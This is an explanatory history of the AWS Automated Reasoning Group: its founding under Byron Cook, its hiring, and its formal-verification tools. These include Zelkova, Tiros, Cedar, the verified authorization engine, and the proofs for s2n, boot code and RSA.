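# The AWS Automated Reasoning Group: founding, growth and history

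## How the group was founded, staffed and placed inside AWS security

The Automated Reasoning Group (ARG) is a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents out computing power, storage and networks over the internet. The computer scientist Byron Cook founded it within AWS's security organisation after he joined the company at the end of 2014. Its members build programs that search for mathematical proofs, and use them to show that parts of the cloud behave as intended, for example that strangers cannot reach a customer's files or that encryption code computes what its designers meant it to.

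Automated reasoning is the use of algorithms to search for proofs in mathematical logic. A related term, formal verification, means proving that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system covers, whereas testing checks only some cases. Cook told the AWS Security Blog that he chose the group's name because he wanted to automate all of the reasoning in formal verification. Amazon markets the results as "provable security". Most of the public information about the group comes from Amazon's publications and interviews with Cook, so the source of each figure matters.

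### Specifications, proofs and the tools that find them

A specification is the exact statement of what a system must or must not do, and nobody can prove a system correct without one. Cook considers writing it by far the hardest part of the work, harder than finding the proof. In *The Great Security Update*, a late 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he used the example of a common compliance rule, that all data at rest is encrypted. He asked whether a toy cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it keeps circling the world through network cables and never lands on a disk. An engineer answers such questions by listing the storage systems and encryption functions that the rule refers to, and after several rounds the statement is precise enough to prove or refute.

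A proof is a finite argument in which every step follows from earlier ones by one of a few accepted rules. For example, the rule modus ponens lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Because the steps can use variables instead of particular values, a short proof can cover infinitely many cases. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or a lot of computing, but checking a finished one is routine work that a machine can do.

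Much of the group's work relies on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Z3 and cvc5. These programs decide whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. Suppose a programmer believes that, for whole numbers, if x > 5 and y > x, then y > 6. She gives the solver the two conditions and y ≤ 6, the opposite of her conclusion. No pair of whole numbers satisfies all three, so her claim holds for every x and y. If she had claimed that y > 7, the solver would have returned the counterexample x = 6 and y = 7.

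Some properties are too complex for a solver to settle on its own, so people use theorem provers such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light. A person (or, lately, an AI) builds the proof, and the computer checks each step. Kathleen Fisher, a cybersecurity researcher who appeared alongside Cook on The Cognitive Revolution, gave the example of CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers proved that the machine instructions it produces mean the same as the original program. She said that writing such proofs takes a huge amount of brainpower.

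Engineers need any tool they use to be sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true if its assumptions hold. Those assumptions can be wrong, as AWS acknowledges in another post. For example, a model may be based on the false assumption that the compiler and processor the program relies on have no bugs.

### Why the halting problem leaves room for useful tools

In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code, loops for ever if H's prediction is "halts", and halts if the prediction is "loops for ever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Many other questions about what software will do run into the same difficulty.

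The theorem rules out only a tool that accepts any program, always finishes and is always right. It is still possible to build one that sometimes gives up but is right whenever it answers. Such a tool is useful if it gives up rarely enough on the programs people care about, and Cook built his early career on that observation.

Cook spent a decade at Microsoft Research, according to *The Hallucination Slayer*, a Fast Company profile (Pavlus, 2025). On the podcast Software Engineering Daily in 2026, he said his best-known project, Terminator, grew out of a car journey with a developer of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The developer kept saying that if one thing happened, another should "eventually" happen. Cook realised that proving such a statement is essentially the same problem as proving that a program halts. Terminator searched for these proofs about device drivers,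 the programs that run keyboards, network cards and video cards. Cook says drivers caused 85% of operating-system crashes in the early 2000s.

A proof that a loop ends typically relies on a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink for ever, such as a counter falling towards zero. Terminator began with a guess at a proof, tried it, and used the failed attempt to improve the guess. Drivers suited the method because they were fairly small, with perhaps 60 loops each and simple data structures. Cook and his colleagues found many driver bugs that could freeze a computer. Cook later applied related tools to models of gene regulation, where he reckoned they could answer perhaps 95% of the questions biologists asked. He concluded that it was best to work as closely as possible with the people who have the problem, since a tool tuned to one niche fails less often. In *A chat with Byron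 Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), an interview with Amazon's chief technology officer, Cook still listed the theoretical limit among the field's biggest challenges and said that it would always make scaling hard.

### Amazon before Cook

Amazon was already using formal methods, as mathematical techniques of this kind are known, when Cook arrived. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 paper by Newcombe and colleagues, describes how the company's engineers had been using TLA+, a language for writing precise models of a design, since 2011 to look for errors in systems that run across many machines. The ARG was not responsible for that work.

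Cook later raised a limitation of TLA+. Engineers use it to model a design, but nothing ties the model to the code that programmers write and keep changing. The notes on his October 2019 talk, CPS-VO's *Formal Methods at Scale*, list this among his team's open problems. They add that the most valuable part of formal verification over time is running it automatically as the code changes, which a model of the design alone does not allow.

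### A single hire

According to University College London's *Automated Reasoning for Amazon Cloud Security*, Amazon approached Cook in 2014 to apply his work to the security of its cloud. Cook, who had been a professor at the university since 2012, says he went looking for a job. He told Software Engineering Daily that he had written all the research papers he wanted to write, so he talked to several potential employers and decided which he preferred. He told Pavlus that he had been looking for "the biggest blast radius" and had watched everyone moving to the cloud. The university wrote its account for a national assessment of how British universities' research has benefited the wider world, so it had a reason to present Amazon as coming to its professor. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon may have approached Cook because it knew he was looking.

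Cook joined in December 2014, according to TWIML AI's biography *Byron Cook*, and he has also given 2014 as the year himself. Young (2026), in *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI*, a report of a talk Cook gave at Columbia University, has 2015 instead, an easy mistake to make about a December start. *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?*, High Scalability's notes on his July 2018 conference talk, says the work began quietly as a pilot project, also in 2014. If that is right, the pilot began either within weeks of his arrival or before it.

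By November 2016, Cook was presenting the group's work to a large public audience. Amazon Science's 2026 retrospective, *A decade of mathematical certainty*, dates the group's launch to 2016. The group also held its first Demo Day that year, where members showed their projects to AWS Security. The tenth anniversary that Amazon celebrated in 2026 therefore counts from the group's public debut, about two years after Cook was hired.

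Cook reported directly to Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer. By Cook's own reckoning he was a low-risk bet, one person who would simply leave if the idea failed. He began by talking to people around the company and reading documentation until he had a list of the top 20 security concerns and close calls. Then he ranked them by how much his kind of tool could help, and kept four or five. They covered

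- the meaning of access policies, the rules that a customer writes for who may do what to which cloud resource;
- the virtual networks that customers set up;
- low-level code for cryptography and for virtualisation, the technique that lets many customers share one machine;
- the protocols by which fleets of machines share secrets and stay in step.

He hired a few friends, and they pursued all of these at once, reasoning that one success would justify the group.

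Cook had pursued moonshots at earlier employers. When he started at Amazon, someone advised him to look for a "moonshot ladder" instead, delivering something every three to six months that would be useful even to people who knew nothing of the larger plan, with each delivery building toward that plan. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that the projects the group could break into small steps did well, while the others languished until the group had earned enough trust to return to them. He also said in the interview that all of the first projects succeeded, presumably meaning that they all did eventually. As a result, he became a bottleneck, and he spent two or three years trying to get each project the people and the place in the company that it needed.

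Cook told Werner that customers ask for the group's work "and thus it gets funded", which he said had not been the case at his previous employers. According to High Scalability, he said in 2018 that some customers gave the proofs as their reason for moving to AWS. Cook is explaining his own group's success, but his account fits the group's place in AWS security. A cloud company's security team has to persuade banks and governments to hand over their data, and it can show them proofs.

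### Security reviews and the early doubters

AWS's security team reviews every new service and feature before launch. The reviewers build a threat model, which sets out how an attacker might strike, decide on defences and plan how the product will meet legal and industry standards. This gave the group a regular way into other teams' products. In 2017 the security team used theorem provers or model checkers on cryptographic protocols, on the software that starts up machines and divides them between customers, and on network designs. (A model checker is a tool that examines every path through a program from every possible input.)

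According to Amazon figures reported by High Scalability, the team reviewed 1,430 services and features that year, 41% more than in 2016. The same figures show that engagements involving formal verification rose by 76%, and that those engagements produced 45% more security findings before launch than in the previous year.

These numbers show that demand for the group was growing, but little else. Amazon gave percentages without the counts behind them, so the 76% could be a rise from 25 engagements to 44 or from 250 to 440. Findings grew more slowly than engagements, so the average engagement found about 18% fewer problems than the year before. The designs may have been improving, or the group may have started with the most troubled systems. The figures also don't measure how serious the findings were or how many of them an ordinary review would have caught.

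Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer who worked on AWS security at the time, told Pavlus that the dictionary entry for "mad scientist" has Cook's picture in the margin, and that he had challenged many of Cook's ideas early on. Cook described how such arguments tend to go on The Cognitive Revolution. He shows a suspected bug to three engineers from the team that owns the code. One agrees that it is a bug, and two say that it could never happen in practice. He said the only way to settle the matter is to build a working attack.

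Results like these helped win over the doubters. Pavlus singles out a vulnerability the group caught in the AWS Key Management Service, which controls the keys customers use to encrypt their data. James Hamilton, another senior Amazon engineer, told him the group had found some "beautiful" bugs that had been there for years without Amazon's best experts or any attacker noticing them. Pavlus doesn't date the Key Management Service flaw or describe it technically, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous it was. The witnesses all work for Amazon, though Brandwine's account is somewhat more credible than the others' because he began as a critic.

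### Hiring from a small field

Cook estimates that perhaps 3,000 people worldwide specialise in this kind of logic, and the group had to recruit from among them. Two of his doctoral students at University College London, Kareem Khazem and Pavle Subotic, took part in the early work. Khazem worked on proofs about boot code, the first code a computer runs when it starts. Subotic helped develop two of the group's tools, Zelkova, which analyses access policies, and Tiros, which analyses networks. In AWS's *Daniel Schwartz-Narbonne shares how automated reasoning is helping achieve the provable security*, Schwartz-Narbonne recalls joining from a postdoctoral post at New York University while Cook was still starting the team.

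Neha Rungta left NASA for the group in 2017, according to theCUBE's *Neha Rungta, AWS*. Her work at NASA's Ames Research Center included symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables in place of actual values. Rustan Leino also joined, and while there he received the award of Computer Aided Verification, a leading conference in the field, for his work on program verification. The group had more than 20 members by October 2018, according to *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018), a blog post by AdaCore, which develops its own verification tools.

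Finding the right people was a bigger obstacle to growing faster than money. According to the CPS-VO notes on Cook's 2019 talk, the tiny pool of experts was limiting Amazon's ability to spread the work across teams. The more advanced tools were so hard to learn that mostly people with doctorates used them, but Amazon wanted recent graduates to both write code and prove it correct. Cook has also said that people who chose mathematical logic over everything else tend to differ culturally from those who join Amazon because they are interested in the cloud, and that he found it hard to find managers who understood both.

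One way around the shortage was to hire professors part-time through the Amazon Scholar programme, which lets them keep their academic posts. The best-documented case is Clark Barrett of Stanford University, described in Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. In July 2018, at the Federated Logic Conference in Oxford, Barrett heard Cook describe how his team was using cvc, an open-source SMT solver. Barrett had been working on cvc for almost 20 years and was stunned to learn that Amazon relied on it.

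His laboratory then received small research grants, followed by larger sums, and in 2023 he became an Amazon Scholar. The money helped produce cvc5, the current version of the solver, which remains open source. Several students and postdoctoral researchers on the project have since taken jobs at Amazon, so the partnership has also helped the company recruit.

Amazon had a practical reason to fund the solver itself, since a "proof" that depends on a buggy SMT solver may be false. The 2019 notes list proving the solvers sound among Cook's unsolved problems. One of Barrett's grants, which Amazon Science's *Clark Barrett* dates to 2020, was for new ways of testing SMT solvers. Barrett says that a typical code change makes the solver do better 80% of the time and worse the other 20%, and only large-scale testing shows which cases got worse. In 2018 Cook said Amazon called the solvers Z3 and CVC4,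 the predecessor of cvc5, tens of millions of times a day. Amazon now reports about a billion calls a day for cvc5 alone. Both counts are Amazon's own, and they measure how much the company uses the solvers, not how many mistakes they prevent.

Cook estimates that he has assembled the largest group of automated reasoning experts in the technology industry, according to Pavlus, who gives no number for Amazon or any rival. The claim is plausible, given that the group includes Leo de Moura, who created Lean, and Daniel Kröning, who co-authored the boot-code work with Cook. But Amazon's ten-year retrospective has no headcount either, and AdaCore's figure of "20+" from 2018 is far too old to settle the question. A current figure would also depend on whom one counts, since Rungta went on to become a director of applied science in AWS Identity, which manages who can log in and what they may do,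 and Amazon Science places Kröning's team in Annapurna, Amazon's chip business.

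## Checking customers' access policies and networks

Access policies and virtual networks suited the new group because solvers can answer most questions about them. A policy is a list of rules with no loops, so the halting problem, which had complicated Cook's work on device drivers, does not arise. A virtual network is a finite set of settings. Customers had already written both in machine-readable form, so one tool could work for every customer.

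Mistakes in these settings can expose data without a break-in. Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) keeps customers' files in containers called buckets, and each bucket's policy determines who can read its files. AWS secures the underlying machines but leaves the policies to the customer. In June 2017 the security company UpGuard reported that Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican National Committee, had left personal details of about 198 million American voters in a bucket that anyone could read. A month later it reported that another contractor had exposed the records of millions of Verizon customers in much the same way, again without any malfunction in S3.

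A customer could test a policy by trying particular requests, but could not try every possible request. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) quotes Stephen Schmidt, now Amazon's chief security officer, as saying that proving whether a company's data is accessible sounds simple but is "actually really hard", especially in complex distributed systems.

### How Zelkova turns a policy into a formula

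*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) described Zelkova, the group's policy tool. Every request to AWS includes a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and some context, such as the internet address it came from. Each rule in a policy either allows or denies certain requests. AWS grants a request if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. Otherwise, AWS refuses it.

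If A₁, A₂ and so on stand for "this allow rule matches", and D₁, D₂ and so on for "this deny rule matches", then the whole policy becomes one formula:

granted = (A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies. Policy P is no more permissive than policy Q if Q grants every request that P grants. The solver looks for a request that P grants but Q does not. If none exists, P is proven to be no more permissive than Q across all possible requests. If the solver finds one, that request is a counterexample. Customers can also write a security requirement as a policy, such as "only our own network may read these files", and check that their real policy grants nothing beyond it, so they don't have to learn a separate specification language.

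Backes and colleagues give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. A university stores a course's files in a folder called cs240. Students should be able to read the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both the exam and the answers. Call that policy X. Suppose the bucket's actual policy, Y, has two rules:

- allow anyone to read any file in cs240;
- deny students access to the answers.

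Every request here is a request to read, so we only need p for the principal and r for the file:

X = (p = students and r = exam) or (p = assistants and (r = exam or r = answers))

Y = (r is in cs240) and not (p = students and r = answers)

To check whether policy Y grants everything that policy X does, the solver looks for a request that satisfies "X and not Y". For files in cs240, Y denies only students who request the answers, and X denies them too. No request satisfies the formula, so Y grants everything that X does.

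The reverse check looks for a request satisfying "Y and not X". A stranger's request for the answers is one. Y's allow rule matches because it covers anyone, the deny rule doesn't match because the stranger is not a student, and X grants strangers nothing. This counterexample shows that anyone on the internet can read the answers, including students who log out first. Extending the deny rule to everyone except the assistants would fix that, but a second check would then find a stranger reading another file in the folder, such as the class roster, because the underlying mistake is the allow rule.

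Real policies can contain subtler errors. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that both appear to accept messages from only one source. One of them adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, so the policy checks the source only if the request includes one. A request without a source passes, which means anyone can send messages to the queue. A search for suspicious patterns could easily miss this, but Zelkova catches it because the formula captures what the prefix means.

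Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, because a policy can use \* to stand for any run of characters and ? for any single one. No known method solves every problem of that kind quickly. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer, or returns "unknown" if they all run out of time. In a sample of a million random questions from 2018, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. At that stage it reported only how two policies compared, and showing users the offending request was still future work.

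### From a proof engine to a switch

Few customers would write a formula, so Amazon built Zelkova into products that run the checks for them. The S3 console began to label each bucket "Public" or "Not Public". S3 Block Public Access followed in 2018. It rejects new bucket policies that would allow public access, according to *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a 2019 post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. If an existing policy is public, the feature blocks everyone outside the bucket owner's account.

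A one-click product needs a definition of "public" that works without any information from the customer. D'Antoni explains in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) that AWS extracts the trusted entities from a policy, such as particular accounts, networks or users. If the policy grants access to anyone outside that limited set, AWS treats it as public. This method works poorly for internet addresses because a single rule can cover thousands or millions of them.

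If the solvers time out, Zelkova returns "unknown", and S3 treats the bucket as public and restricts access. This protects the data but may shut out people who should have access. Amazon gives the example of a smart lock that relies on such a check and keeps its owner out of the house. Upgrading a solver is therefore risky. When Amazon tried to replace CVC4 with the newer cvc5, some questions that CVC4 had settled within the 30-second limit no longer finished in time, so the company ran both.

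IAM Access Analyzer, launched in 2019, drops the yes-or-no question. (IAM, Identity and Access Management, is the AWS system that controls access.) *Stratified abstraction of access control policies*, the paper on its engine, describes a way to summarise a policy as a short list of positive statements about who has access. Take a policy that allows requests from network A or network B, also allows requests from organisation 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The tool reports three findings:

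- anyone on network A has access;
- organisation 2 has access;
- organisation 1 has access from network B.

The statement about organisation 2 is slightly too broad, because the policy refuses that organisation's members when they come from network B. Amazon accepted such overstatements to keep the findings short. The findings never leave out anyone who has access, which would be a more dangerous mistake.

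The customer then reviews the findings and decides which ones are acceptable, and a hurried administrator can still approve a bad one. A solver cannot make this decision, because a proof about a policy does not show that the customer wanted that policy. An open bucket may be a leak or a public website, and the formula is the same for both. Customers still have to judge the findings, although they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask", as AWS promised in an early introduction to Zelkova. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, an abstract for a talk about Access Analyzer, more accurately describes a service that discovers properties and has customers identify the ones they intended.

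Automatic checking also explains most of the growth in solver calls. By Amazon's count, they rose from a thousand a day to a billion in the five years to 2022. Cook had cited tens of millions in 2018, and Amazon Science now puts the total for the group's services at "billions". Access Analyzer adds to the number by rechecking a policy whenever it changes, and periodically in case it missed a change.

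### Tiros and the question of what can reach what

A policy governs who may use a resource, while network settings determine whether a message can get to it at all. Sean McLaughlin presented Tiros, the group's tool for networks, at the 2016 Demo Day, and according to Amazon Science, Zelkova began as an offshoot of that work. Tiros reads the settings of a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's private network inside AWS, and turns them into logical facts. For a simple network, these might be:

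- the database is in subnet S, one section of the network;
- the database has a public address;
- the database's firewall accepts connections from anywhere;
- subnet S has no route to the internet.

General rules describe how AWS networks behave. For example, outside traffic reaches a machine if the machine has a public address, its subnet has a route to the internet, and every firewall on the way lets it through. From these facts and rules, the tool can prove that outsiders cannot reach the database. An engineer might later add an internet route so that another machine in the subnet can download updates. The tool would then find that outsiders can reach the database, even though nobody changed the database itself and each setting looks reasonable on its own.

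*Reachability analysis for AWS based networks*, a 2019 paper, describes several ways of encoding such facts for different reasoning engines. Some solvers use the fact that adding a connection to a network can never cut off a machine that was reachable before. All Things Distributed says, without giving supporting measurements, that Tiros checks every pathway in milliseconds, while a large company might need months or years to do so by hand.

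Tiros first reached customers through Amazon Inspector, a service that looks for security weaknesses. Since 2020 it has also powered VPC Reachability Analyzer, which reports whether traffic can get from one point in a network to another and, if not, identifies the component blocking it. A related service, Network Access Analyzer, looks for network paths that violate a customer's requirements. As AWS's *What is Network Access Analyzer?* explains, a customer can specify that its production and development networks must stay isolated from each other. DaCosta's *Formally Verifying Security and Compliance Mandates using AWS Network Access Analyzer* described customers using the service to prove that they met their compliance requirements.

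Amazon has the same problem on a larger scale. *Using mathematics to validate network configurations* (DaCosta, November 2026) describes static analysis of deployed networks, which examines their settings without sending traffic through them. The aim is to catch sensitive data leaking between partitions, the parts of a network that must stay separate. Amazon says this "helps reduce the risk" of a leak, a more modest claim than the mathematical certainty it often advertises.

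Someone still has to specify which parts must stay separate, and asking every team to write that down would be slow. In a June talk at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, Tristan (2026) described using automated reasoning to discover the context Amazon's systems operate in. AWS can then prove facts about network reachability and authorization for thousands of services without their developers writing any specifications.

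### What customers have said

Most public customer accounts of these tools come through Amazon, which chose the customers and would not feature those who found the tools confusing or useless in its marketing. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates was an early user of both Zelkova and Tiros. In a statement published by Amazon, its lead cloud security architect said Zelkova gave assurance that the firm's policies did not let data leak out. He added that experts could write down their understanding once and apply it mechanically, instead of doing slow, error-prone manual reviews. Amazon Science also names the insurer USAA and the software company GoTo as users of Access Analyzer.

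Stedi, a business-software company, provides better evidence of demand. It wanted to prove that its own employees could never reach customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker the company built for AWS policies on top of the Z3 solver. Stedi had no reason to promote Amazon's tools, and it thought the method worth its engineers' time. Its experience supports the approach, although it is not an independent test of Zelkova.

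### Cedar

Zelkova analyses a policy, but a separate program, the authorization engine, decides whether to grant each request. If that program has a bug, it may grant a request that Zelkova has proved the policy forbids. Amazon teams therefore began to prove properties of the programs that make these decisions.

One result was Cedar, an open-source policy language for customers' own applications, such as a photo-sharing service that decides who can see which album. The Stack's *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents* notes that developers usually mix such checks with the rest of an application's code. Cedar puts them in separate policies. According to the talk abstract *Cedar*, the language has a "sound and complete logical encoding", so the formula for a policy is true of exactly the requests the policy grants. A developer can reorganise a set of policies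 and then prove that nobody has gained or lost access.

Cedar's developers first wrote a simple model of the engine in Dafny, Rustan Leino's programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved safety and security properties of the model. They wrote the engine itself by hand in Rust, which is better suited to fast code, and ran millions of automatically generated tests to check that the two agreed. The process found dozens of bugs in both the model and the engine, according to *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023). The team later spent six months building a model in the theorem prover Lean and proving its key properties, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

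One of the theorems concerns the validator, which checks policies before use against a description of the application's data. If the policies pass and the data fits the description, no request can cause a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. Such errors matter because Cedar ignores any policy that produces one, according to AWS's slides for the 2023 talk. If the ignored policy forbade access, the request may go through.

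The proofs apply to Cedar's models, and only testing connects those models to the Rust code. Amazon wanted a tighter connection for the engine that controls access to AWS itself.

### Replacing the engine behind AWS

The AWS authorization engine serves more than 200 services and makes over a billion decisions a second. By 2019 the original Java program had been in use for about a decade, and Amazon's engineers were finding it harder to be sure that complex changes were safe. They decided to replace it with a verified program that behaved the same way. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project and won an award at a leading software-engineering conference in 2025. Its authors include Leino, McLaughlin and Neha Rungta, but not Cook, and they come from a wider set of Amazon teams than the original group.

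They began by reading the old engine's code and documentation and writing a specification of what it did. They then tested the specification against the engine, which exposed 13 differences. They also proved 52 lemmas, or small theorems, about the specification. One states that a matching deny rule always overrides an allow rule, as Zelkova's formula also does.

Next the team wrote the new engine in Dafny and proved that each of its procedures gives the same result as the specification on every input. The specification had to be clear but could be slow. Its definition of wildcard matching, for example, is a few lines long but can take exponential time. The engine uses a faster method whose running time grows with the square of the input's length. The team wrote almost 12,000 lines of specification and proof for fewer than 3,000 lines of working code.

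The proofs were hard to maintain. Most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to that proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs less likely to break by spelling out more of the steps, which left less for the solver to work out.

AWS needed Java, so the team also built a compiler that turns Dafny into Java that looks handwritten. The engineers who ran the old engine could then review the new one without learning Dafny. Nobody proved the compiler correct, so the assurance still depends partly on those reviews and on tests of the compiler. Even so, Chakarov and colleagues argue that their engine offers higher assurance than Cedar because they compiled the proved program instead of rewriting it by hand.

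Throughout 2023 the new engine ran silently beside the old one on real requests. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by gaps in the specification. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates, reasoning that a policy change takes seconds to spread across a global network anyway. The old engine kept them, so the two engines occasionally reached different decisions. A proof could not have caught this, because the new engine matched its specification.

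The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. At a billion decisions a second, that is less than 12 days of traffic, so the test could easily have missed a discrepancy that occurred once a month. After the launch in early 2024, the team kept the old engine running in the background for another month and found no differences. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because it relies on Amazon's private records.

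The new engine also cut the average time per decision by 65% across all services, although Amazon published no absolute times. Any careful rewrite of a ten-year-old program might have produced some of that gain. The proofs let the engineers optimise aggressively, since they could show that each faster version still met the specification. The engineers report that no optimisation caused a wrong decision during testing.

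## Proving Amazon's own cryptography, virtualization and storage

The programs that run the cloud are harder to reason about than its access policies. A loop may run a different number of times for each input, so a tool cannot list the steps in advance. In C, the language of much low-level code, one faulty instruction can overwrite memory that belongs to another part of the program. When two tasks run at once, the result can depend on which reaches a step first, and two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Programmers also keep changing the code, and a proof applies to only one version.

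Cryptography offers some relief, because its programs are fairly short and public standards set out exactly what they should compute.

### s2n

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In June 2015 Amazon released s2n, its own open-source implementation of TLS, after researchers found vulnerabilities in existing ones. In *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library*, Dodds counts about 6,000 lines of code in s2n, against 70,000 for the TLS part of OpenSSL, a widely used alternative. Amazon hired his employer, Galois, which specialises in formal methods, to work with the ARG on proving parts of s2n correct.

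They began with HMAC, a method for computing a short tag from a message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key and recomputes the tag to find out whether anyone has altered the message. The US standard defines it in one line:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short string. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. The definition takes three lines in Cryptol, Galois's language for specifying cryptography. The C code takes 103 lines, according to Galois's *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*.

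The C code is more complicated partly because messages arrive over a network in pieces. It keeps a running state, s, and updates it with each piece. The engineers wrote a second, more detailed specification that works the same way, and then had to show that cutting up a message never changes its tag. The key step is

update(update(s, a), b) = update(s, a ‖ b)

Processing piece a and then piece b has the same effect as processing them together. Applying this rule repeatedly merges any number of pieces into one. The engineers completed that argument in the theorem prover Coq.

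The team used Galois's Software Analysis Workbench to compare the C code with the detailed specification. The tool runs the code on variables instead of actual values and produces a formula for everything the code does to memory. A solver then proves that the code and the specification agree on every key and message, but only for the lengths the engineers chose for that run. TLS messages can be about 16,000 bytes long, and checking every length would have taken too much time, so the team checked six message lengths, three key lengths and six hash functions, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. The engineers describe this as short of a full proof. They also assumed that the hash function code was correct.

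A program can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is flawed. The team therefore proved that its definition of HMAC was equivalent to one that academic researchers had already analysed. Those researchers had shown that, under certain assumptions about the hash function, nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random bits.

The engineers then verified a random number generator and the TLS handshake, the exchange in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection. They proved that s2n follows only sequences of messages that the TLS standard allows. The work exposed a bug, which the developers promptly fixed. Verifying the handshake took eight months, while HMAC and the random number generator had taken about three months each.

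From November 2016 the proofs ran automatically alongside s2n's ordinary tests whenever a programmer proposed a change. Over roughly the next year they ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times. Not every change touched the verified code, so the 956 runs make the proofs look slightly more robust to changes than they were. The engineers also run the proofs on deliberately broken copies of s2n, including one with the old handshake bug, to check that the tools still catch the errors.

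### Boot code

The group aimed for a weaker property, memory safety, in the boot code of Amazon's data centres. A memory-safe program reads and writes only within the bounds of the variables it may use. If a program copies an 80-byte message into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length, the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and the sender chooses their contents.

Engineers can hardly see what boot code is doing while it runs. Schwartz-Narbonne told AWS that the code has no file system to record data in, and that adding code to observe it can make the program too big for its chip. The group used CBMC, an open-source model checker for C that turns each line of code into an equation relating the computer's state before and after that line runs. A solver then determines whether any starting state can lead to an out-of-bounds write. CBMC unrolls loops a limited number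 of times, so the result covers every input only if no loop can run more times than that.

Boot code also talks directly to hardware, which can change the contents of memory while the program is running. The group worked with AWS's infrastructure engineers to model every effect the hardware could have. Schwartz-Narbonne says the finished proof covers every boot configuration, device configuration and boot source, and reruns when developers change the code. The proof doesn't cover any hardware behaviour missing from the model, and memory-safe boot code can still start the wrong software.

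Every such proof relies on assumptions it doesn't prove. Cook pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that even someone who also verified the processor would still be assuming the laws of physics.

### Verified arithmetic

The s2n proofs had assumed that the hash functions were correct. A later project, *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, verified one of them, SHA-384, and the cipher AES-256-GCM in Amazon's general cryptographic library, but again only for fixed input sizes. The group then took a different approach for s2n-bignum, a library of arithmetic on very large numbers. An RSA key, which many websites use to prove their identity, typically has 2,048 bits or more, while a processor multiplies 64 bits at a time. Programmers write the library's routines in assembly, the language closest to the machine's own instructions, to make them as fast as possible.

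Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* gives the specification of a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. In plain English, it has three parts:

- before the routine runs, its machine code is in memory and locations x and y hold the numbers a and b;
- afterwards, location z holds a × b;
- nothing else has changed, apart from some registers and flags that the routine may use as scratch space.

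Without the last part, a routine that multiplied correctly but corrupted a neighbouring number would pass.

The proofs use HOL Light, a theorem prover that team member John Harrison created. HOL Light steps through the machine code using a model of the processor, with variables in place of actual numbers. The engineer supplies statements that should hold at various points in the code and proves each from the one before, which leaves a problem in pure mathematics.

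Because these proofs are about machine code, they don't depend on a compiler. AWS (2024) lists three main remaining assumptions: that the model matches real processors, that the specification is right, and that HOL Light is sound. The team checks the first by running instructions with random inputs on real chips and comparing the results with the model, according to Amazon Science's *Better-performing “25519” elliptic-curve cryptography*.

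### Is verified code faster?

In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Cook claimed that verified code often runs faster than the unverified code it replaces. He said this is because fixing the bugs found during verification often speeds up a program, and because engineers will try bolder optimizations when they can prove a change is safe.

RSA is the best example of the second. On Graviton2, an Amazon processor, multiplying two 64-bit numbers is about ten times as expensive as adding them. The team therefore used Karatsuba's method, which replaces some multiplications with additions. Split each number into a high and a low half, so that x = x₁B + x₀ and y = y₁B + y₀. The obvious way to compute xy needs four smaller multiplications: x₁y₁, x₁y₀, x₀y₁ and x₀y₀. But the two middle products matter only as a sum, and

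x₁y₀ + x₀y₁ = (x₁ + x₀)(y₁ + y₀) − x₁y₁ − x₀y₀

so three multiplications are enough. For 12 × 34, they are 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 7 = 21. The middle term is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

The team also moved some of the multiplication to a part of the chip that handles several numbers at once. Amazon Science reports these results, in signatures per second:

| Key size | Before | After | Gain |
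|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 299 | 541 | 81% |
| 3,072 bits | 95 | 127 | 33% |
| 4,096 bits | 42 | 81 | 94% |

The team did not use Karatsuba's method for the 3,072-bit keys, which gained the least.

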